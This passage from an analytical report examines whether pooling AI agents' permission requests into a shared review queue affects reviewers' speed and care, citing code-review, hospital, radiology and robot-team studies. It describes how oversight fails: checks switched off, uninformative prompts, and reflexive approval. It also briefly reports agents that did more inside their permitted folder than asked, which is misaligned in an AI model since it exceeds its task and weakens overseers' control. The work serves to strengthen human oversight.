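### Whether more effort would catch more errors

A reviewer can try hard and still learn nothing if the request doesn't contain the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions had gone through without a prompt, sometimes because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports evidently belong to both groups.)

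A request to run "python3 setup.py" is one example of an uninformative prompt. It looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. Rereading the line doesn't help. A reviewer has to open the script, as Carla would, and that extra effort could catch an error.

A reviewer may also lack knowledge that only the agent's user has. Several people in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the folder they had permission to use but did more there than anyone had asked. A reviewer has to know what the task was to notice this. Emil was both quick and careful because he had written the software. If pooling sends his agents' requests to four colleagues who haven't seen the code, they may miss more errors than he would, however hard they try.

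Reviewers' unfamiliarity with the task is a better reason to expect less care in a pool than the argument about ownership, and it calls for a different response. A manager who thinks the reviewers are slacking might watch them more closely, but reviewers who don't know the task need a description of it. Unfamiliarity also matters more for some requests than others. Anyone on the team can see that a command would wipe a production database, while only a few may know that a particular customer's records must stay in a particular country.

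### How reviewing differs from treating patients or serving customers

Physicians and cashiers who put in less effort usually get slower, but someone reviewing AI agents' requests can get faster, because the easiest response to a request is to approve it. If a team's reviews keep getting shorter after it pools its queues, that might be more worrying than if they had slowed down.

Reviewers are tempted to approve everything because most requests are approved anyway, and doing so carries little risk for them because errors are rare. They may go for months without hearing of a mistake, whereas a cashier who scans the wrong item may hear about it from the customer within a minute.

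Reviews can also be very short. When a question takes seconds to answer, the reviewer has nothing to manage, whereas the Californian physicians could act on their sense of ownership during visits that lasted hours.

A waiting agent appears as a line on a screen and, unlike a patient in a waiting room, doesn't look ill or complain. Reviewers may feel little ownership of it even in a dedicated queue, in which case there is less ownership to lose when queues are pooled.

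### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant's mistake contributed to at least one traffic violation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

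Nothing in the preliminary report supports using this case as an example of how pooling affects care, even though the assistant worked in what Waymo calls a general pool. The report contains no information about how busy the team was, how long the assistant took, or what the assistant could see. Pooled requests have no owner until someone takes them, but someone had taken this one and answered it wrongly, which could also happen with a dedicated queue. The assistant may have been careless or in a hurry, but may equally have had a poor view of the bus or misunderstood the question.

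One error also doesn't show that errors are common. To compare Waymo's pool with any other arrangement, researchers would need to know how many questions its assistants answer and how many they get wrong. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

The Austin incident shows that a wrong answer from a human can affect what a vehicle does. The vehicle had stopped correctly and moved off only after the human told it there was no active school bus. The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the incident casts doubt on this.

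The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its report in March 2026. It is also looking at other incidents in Austin, including one on 25 March that Talk1370 reported. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Experiments with teams of robots

The closest thing to a direct test is *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014), in which 24 pairs of people looked for victims in a simulated disaster. Each pair had 24 robots, which half the pairs split into 12 per person and the other half shared. The robots mostly steered themselves, while people watched the video and marked each victim on a map.

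Pairs who shared the robots found and missed about as many victims as the others, and made about as many errors. None of these differences was statistically significant. But people who shared reported less effort and less frustration.

Gao and colleagues think partners who shared got the same results with less effort because they helped each other, but it could also be that people who share can slack off without harming the results. The busier partner reported a lower workload in pairs who shared than in the other pairs, while the less busy partner's workload was similar in both groups. If one partner had been slacking, the less busy partner's workload should have been lower in pairs who shared. Partners who shared also differed more in how many victims each found, which fits either explanation.

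Talking may have helped as well. Pairs who shared talked for about three minutes per session, and the other pairs talked for less than one minute. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors.

The experiment had only 12 pairs of each kind, so it cannot rule out a modest loss of care. When partners shared, both could also see every robot's video, so one might spot a victim that the other had overlooked. This redundancy, which a pooled queue doesn't have, could have made up for some loss of attention by each person.

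Gao and colleagues also ran a computer simulation in which one operator sometimes ignored the queue for five seconds, and the partner ended up with more of the work. They warn that operators can more easily reduce their effort when they share robots. This concern is reasonable, but the researchers built the laziness into the simulation and didn't report seeing it in their participants.

Earlier experiments with a similar set-up were no more conclusive. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) called the effects of team organization "equivocal". One result from this research does count against sharing. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien report that people who shared robots later deleted nearly half the marks they had made on the map, compared with about 16% for people with their own robots. The researchers attribute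 this to confusion. Software that gives each request to exactly one reviewer would prevent much of that confusion.

Wang, Lewis and Chien also compared pairs who controlled all the robots jointly with pairs who split them up. Joint pairs found more victims but also missed more of those that appeared on their screens. But the pairs chose their own approach, and eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, compared with three of the 12 pairs that split the robots up. Pairs with such robots found more and missed more overall, so the robots may explain much of the difference.

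In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), pairs did best when both people had the same role and could divide the work as they liked. They did worse when experimenters assigned them different roles, and 25 of the 28 participants preferred equal roles. This is evidence against forcing people to specialize, but dedicated queues don't require specialization.

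### What a pool offers overseers

Shorter waits can improve oversight as well as save time. When approval takes too long, people look for ways to avoid it. Even with nobody else in the queue, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A developer whose agent has to wait 24 minutes for a colleague's approval would presumably be even more tempted to skip the checks.

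Shorter waits in a pooled queue could outweigh a small loss of care if they lead fewer users to let requests skip review. Suppose reviewers with dedicated queues catch 90% of the dangerous requests they see, but delays lead users to let 20% of all requests skip review. Of 100 dangerous requests, the team stops 72. If pooled reviewers catch only 85% but just 5% of requests skip review, the team stops about 81. Comparing only the requests that reached a reviewer would wrongly favor dedicated queues in this example. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly waiting drives people to avoid oversight.

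A pool also keeps working when somebody is ill or at lunch. If one of Waymo's centres has an outage, Waymo's software moves the work to another. With a strictly dedicated queue, an absent reviewer's agents either wait or go ahead without review.

A team can also match requests to expertise. Waymo sends its most complex cases to a specialized group in the United States, and its other assistants may answer only the types of question they are certified for. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, Article 26(2) of the European AI Act requires those who deploy an AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A pool of qualified reviewers could presumably meet that requirement. But each restriction on who may answer which requests splits the pool into smaller ones, which loses some of the time that pooling saves.

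Pooling may also make reviewers less likely to grow too trusting of any one agent, because each reviewer spends less time with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between tasks for this reason, and to prevent fatigue. In a pool of five, each reviewer would see only about a fifth of any one agent's requests. Pooling helps less if all the agents run on the same model and are equally reliable, because the reviewer would still see one harmless request after another. Someone who works with a single agent for months may also learn where it tends to go wrong, and pooling could make that harder.

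Pooling can also spread fatigue more evenly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire, and argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. Dedicated queues can overload one person while others have little to do. Suppose five reviewers get 320 quick prompts a day between them, with 200 from one reviewer's agents and 30 from each of the others'. If everyone catches 17% of dangerous commands in their first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, the team catches about 11% with dedicated queues. If they pool the prompts and answer 64 each, they catch about 14%.

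None of this helps much when every agent needs a person at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests, a backlog, and delayed answers that in some cases added to the congestion. Pooling relies on reviewers having idle time, and in a surge like this they have none. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more of them or take vehicles out of service. Someone who manages AI agents could similarly pause some of them, so that reviewers don't have to choose between letting the queue grow and answering carelessly.

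## Ways to share a queue and keep each person answerable

A team can share a queue and still hold individuals answerable for the requests in it. Each way of doing this addresses a particular cause of slow or careless work, and helps little if the cause is something else. For example, naming an owner for each request doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the agent's task.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Where researchers have tested it |
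|---|---|---|
| Name one person on arrival | Nobody owns a waiting request | Code review, emergency departments |
| Reassign after a time limit | The owner is busy or absent | Apparently nowhere, though radiology software offers it |
| Let software choose the next job | People leave awkward work for later or for others | Only indirectly, in radiology and emergency departments |
| Small teams with their own agents | Effort is hard to see in a large group | Partly, in emergency departments and a call centre |
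| Return follow-ups to the same overseer | People don't see the results of their answers | Apparently nowhere |
| Show everyone's results | Nobody looks at individual work | Emergency departments, primary care |
| Plant test requests | Careless approval goes unnoticed | Once, to measure care rather than improve it |

### Naming one person on arrival

The best evidence comes from Meta, where a colleague must accept an engineer's code change before it goes into use. The engineer can ask a particular person or a whole team to review it. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that requests to teams were slow because of the bystander effect, in which each member expects somebody else to respond.

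In spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with about 12,500 engineers. For half of them, review requests sent to a team went only to the team. For the other half, software also assigned each request to one person, chosen at random from the three most suitable reviewers. This cut the time in review by 11.6%, which includes waiting and reviewing but not the engineer's own corrections. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (p = 0.37). Changes that already had a named reviewer were not significantly delayed either, though one developer had worried that named reviewers would neglect their other reviews.

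A code change awaiting approval is much like an AI agent's request. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence than the hospital comparisons, and it supports the idea that work without an owner gets neglected. However, a named reviewer also gets a personal notification, and a reminder without any sense of ownership might have sped up reviews just as much. The experiment didn't measure missed faults, so it shows that naming a reviewer made reviews faster but not that it kept reviewers careful.

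Meta named an individual but kept the team, so colleagues could presumably still step in. The Mayo Clinic's emergency department in Arizona went further and made one physician responsible for each patient. Until June 2012, its physicians chose patients' charts from a common rack. After that, a computer assigned each patient to a physician 60 seconds after the patient registered. Each physician received three patients at the start of a shift and then new ones in rotation. The assignments stopped 90 minutes before the shift ended, or earlier if the physician had already received 16 patients.

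*Emergency Department Rotational Patient Assignment* (Traub, Stewart and colleagues, 2015) compared the years before and after the change. The median stay fell from 232 to 207 minutes, the median wait for a physician from 39 to 22 minutes, and complaints from 9.0 to 5.4 per 1,000 visits. The physicians' salaries did not depend on productivity, so pay cannot explain the improvement. But the hospital's wards were less full in the second year, and the department had slightly more physician hours per patient. Adjusting for such differences reduced the drop in length of stay from 11% to 8%. The share of patients who returned within 72 hours did not change significantly after adjustment, which is only weak evidence about the quality of care.

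Queueing theory predicts that rotation will waste capacity, but Traub and colleagues think the benefit of assigning patients immediately outweighed that loss. Other ways of involving a physician early may work just as well. *Physician in Triage Versus Rotational Patient Assignment* (Traub, Bartley and colleagues, 2016) found no significant difference between rotation and placing a physician at triage.

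Rosenow, Aguirre and colleagues report in *Resident Productivity in the Emergency Department* that trainee physicians also saw more patients after a computer began assigning patients to them, with the average rising from 4.46 to 6.52 per shift. The department may not have treated more people overall, because senior physicians might otherwise have seen the extra patients.

Physicians at the Mayo Clinic had mixed feelings about rotation, which became known as "mercilessly fair". They disliked being responsible for people in the waiting room before they had the means to treat them fully. Reviewers might feel the same if the rotation assigned them three long plans in a row.

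### Reassigning a request after a time limit

If software assigned requests to the five reviewers in strict rotation and nobody else could step in, a request would spend about 19 minutes in the system, compared with 9.3 minutes in a pool and 30 with ordinary dedicated queues. Assigning requests this early loses almost half of the time that pooling saves, because some requests wait for Ana while Ben is free.

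When each request has an owner, a reassignment rule can recover much of the benefit of sharing a queue. Under this rule, any free colleague takes over a request that its owner has not started within a set time.

| Arrangement | Average time in system |
|---|---|
| Pool, with no owner until somebody is free | 9.3 min |
| Owner named in rotation, reassignment after 3 minutes | At most 12.3 min |
| Owner named in rotation, reassignment after 5 minutes | At most 14.3 min |
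| Owner named in rotation, no reassignment | 19 min |
| Ordinary dedicated queues | 30 min |

The figures for reassignment are upper bounds. If nobody started any request until the time limit and all requests then joined an ordinary pool, the average time would be 9.3 minutes plus the limit. The actual rule does at least as well because owners can start requests before the limit. A three-minute limit therefore recovers at least two-thirds of the time lost by naming owners early.

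These calculations assume that reviewers work at the same speed under every arrangement, but people may slow down when requests have no owner. If reviewers in an ordinary pool worked about 6.5% more slowly, the pool would take 12.3 minutes, the same as naming with a three-minute limit. Naming with that limit would therefore save time if it prevented a larger slowdown.

A short time limit may weaken the sense of ownership that naming is meant to create. With rotation alone, 58% of requests would still be waiting after three minutes. Fewer would wait that long if colleagues helped, but many would still pass to someone else, and reviewers might stop thinking of waiting requests as theirs. Reviewers could also avoid a difficult request by letting its time run out. A manager could discourage this by recording who had the request first and whether that person was free.

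When a request passes the limit, software could assign it to a particular colleague who is free. If the request instead becomes available to everyone, once again nobody owns it. Radiology Today describes a product that first assigns a scan to the most suitable radiologist. If that person cannot read it in time, the product offers it to a wider group of specialists and eventually to everyone qualified. The article doesn't test whether radiologists read scans faster or more carefully with the product.

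### Choosing the next job or receiving it

When people choose their own next job, they can leave the awkward ones to colleagues. Choosing can also waste time even when nobody shares the queue. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) studied 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who each had their own queue. The radiologists often skipped ahead to a case that resembled the last one or that they expected to finish quickly. This made them slower overall, especially when they chose the quickest cases.

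In an online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues estimate that taking a case out of order added roughly 5–9% to reading time for radiologists with little experience. Jumping to the case they expected to be shortest added about four percentage points more. Health Imaging reports an overall increase of 13% and a loss to the practice of 2,494 hours a year. Reading times rose partly because looking through a queue for the next case takes time. Radiologists got faster when similar cases happened to follow one another, but slower when they grouped the cases themselves.

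In a shared queue, people pick more easy jobs as they get busier. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 90,000 visits to an emergency department where physicians chose patients from a common list. Each additional patient already in a physician's care raised the odds of choosing an easy patient next by 18%. Easy patients left sooner, so choosing them improved productivity in the short run, but the physicians who did this most were less productive in the long run.

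The published version, *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), uses six years of data. It finds that a preference for easy patients seemed to increase the number treated per shift, but was associated with lower output after adjusting for the complexity of the work. Physicians also learned less from easy cases. Both versions include a laboratory experiment, which is harder to rely on than the hospital data. Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of data in Francesca Gino's co-written papers, reports that she handled the experiment's data and that the other researchers never had the raw files. Gino did not collect or analyse the hospital data.

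When people choose their own tasks from a shared queue, pay can make their choices worse. WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results* (2023) describes a study of 115 radiologists who worked remotely, chose scans from a pool and often earned a fee for each one. Across 2.1 million scans, they tended to take those that paid well for the effort involved, even when less rewarding scans had higher priority. This mostly delayed medium-priority scans, such as those of patients waiting to go home, rather than the most urgent ones.

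Bernardo Quiroga, one of the researchers, suggests that the software could hide some attractive routine scans when other scans are near their deadlines. A team of reviewers could similarly hide quick commands when a plan has waited too long. Quiroga expects this to cost almost nothing, but the article reports no trial of it.

These studies suggest letting software set the order of jobs, though not necessarily first come, first served. Kagan's workers made fewer errors when they had to do easy jobs first. The radiologists lost time by choosing the order themselves, so their results don't contradict Kagan's.

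Software that only recommends a person may change little. In another experiment at Meta, with 28,000 engineers, Rigby and colleagues moved less busy reviewers up the list of suggestions. Based on past data, the top-ranked reviewer's workload should have fallen by 73%, but it fell by only 18%. Engineers looked further down the list when the top suggestion seemed unsuitable, and reviews finished no sooner.

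### Small teams and returning requests

If people slack because nobody can see them in a large group, small teams with their own AI agents might help, but requests would take longer. If the five reviewers split into a pair and a group of three, each with a proportional share of the agents, the average request would take about 14 minutes instead of 9.3 by the standard formulas. The relative slowdown is smaller when a large pool splits into teams of about ten, as in the earlier example of 50 call-centre agents.

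Researchers have tested only parts of this design. Patel and Vinson (2005), in *Team assignment system*, studied a hospital that assigned emergency patients in rotation to teams of one physician, two nurses and usually a technician. Traub and colleagues report that patients there saw a physician 9.5 minutes sooner. But each team had only one physician, so each physician in effect had a dedicated queue. Linderman's sales teams had several people who did the same job, but the teams shared their calls with the whole district. Chan's self-managing physicians are closer to the design, since pairs of them shared patients and could see each other work.

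If an agent's follow-up requests went back to the reviewer who answered its first one, that reviewer could see the consequences of their decision and would already know what the agent was trying to do.

Returning follow-ups to the original reviewer need not add much delay if they are rare and go to the front of the line. In the five-reviewer example, each reviewer is busy 80% of the time and, when busy, needs another six minutes on average to finish the current request. A follow-up would therefore wait about 4.8 minutes, compared with 3.3 minutes for an ordinary request in the pool. If the original reviewer were on leave, the follow-up could go to a colleague after a set time.

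There seems to be no published test of this rule, but reviewers already tend to return to the same people's work. In Meta's model for predicting who would review a change, the most useful input was how long someone had recently spent looking at the same engineer's changes. That doesn't show whether familiarity makes reviewers better at the job. A reviewer who keeps reviewing the same agent's work might also come to trust it too much.

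### Showing people each other's results

Putting a worker's name in a record does little if nobody looks at the record. *Closing the Productivity Gap* (Song, Tucker and colleagues, 2018) studied an emergency department that had privately told physicians how they compared with their colleagues, then began to show them the comparison with names. A second department did not make this change. Both departments also shared tips for working more productively.

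Public feedback was associated with a 10.9% improvement in productivity, and the lowest-ranked physicians improved most. Song and colleagues found no loss of service quality. In a supplement, they repeated the analysis with 100 random dates in place of the real one, and the real date ranked first. The extra improvement among low-ranked physicians is less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bottom two but not for the bottom four or five.

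Physicians may have worked faster because colleagues could see their results. But the names also showed whose advice was worth following, and Song and colleagues emphasize this second explanation. A team that published a ranking without sharing advice might therefore gain less.

Results elsewhere vary. *Public Performance Metrics* (Jen et al., 2020) found that physicians triaged more patients per hour when an emergency department displayed their individual figures. UCLA Anderson Review describes a five-month experiment with 199 primary care doctors in which comparing them with their peers lowered their job satisfaction without improving their performance.

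Rankings can also be unfair. In *Association Between Emergency Physician Length of Stay Rankings and Patient Characteristics* (2020), Chang, Baugh and colleagues ranked 62 emergency physicians by how long their patients stayed. Adjusting for differences in their patients moved 39 of the physicians into a different quarter of the ranking. The American College of Emergency Physicians warns in *Addressing Public Reporting of Individual Physician Metrics* (2025) that reports that name individual physicians may not give enough context. A reviewer who gets long plans to check would likewise look slow beside colleagues who get single commands.

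Rankings by speed are especially risky for people who approve requests. Emil and Farah would tie for first because each takes three minutes per request, although Farah misses six in ten dangerous commands. Carla, who catches nine in ten, would tie with Dev for last, and her easiest way to move up would be to open fewer files. Physicians in the study by Song and colleagues apparently got faster without getting worse, but reviewers can speed up by reading less.

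Meta guarded against this by monitoring how long reviewers looked at each change, and would have reconsidered its new system if that time had dropped. Such a check could reveal that someone like Farah had started to rush, but would miss someone like Dev, who keeps a request open for nine minutes while reading the news.

### Planting test requests with known answers

A manager can measure care directly by occasionally adding a fake dangerous request to the queue and checking whether the reviewer refuses it. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The experiment Anthropic commissioned used the same method to measure how many people noticed a dangerous command, but nobody seems to have tested whether planting such requests regularly makes overseers of AI agents more careful.

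Planted requests would give a manager an answer much sooner than waiting for real errors. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer answers 64 a day, that reviewer would take about seven months to see ten dangerous ones. With one planted request for every 50 real ones, each reviewer would see ten planted ones in about eight working days. With five reviewers, the extra work would raise the average time a request spends waiting and under review from 9.3 to about 9.8 minutes.

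The manager can tell Carla from Farah with ten planted requests. If passing requires at least seven correct refusals, Carla has about a 1% chance of failing and Farah has about a 5% chance of passing. The manager must still count refusals of harmless requests as errors.

Planted requests could make reviewers more careful, as well as measure how careful they are. Reviewers would learn the same day that they had missed a planted request, whereas a missed real one might stay hidden for months. Dangerous requests would also be less rare, which could make reviewers better at spotting real ones. But if the planted requests are easy to recognize, reviewers may learn to catch only those. The software must also make sure that a planted request isn't carried out if someone approves it.

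Small differences take far longer to detect. To tell a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous requests from one who catches 80%, a manager would need about 200 planted requests for each, which would take more than seven months at the same rate. A manager could therefore use a monthly score to identify someone who approves almost anything, but not to rank careful reviewers against each other.
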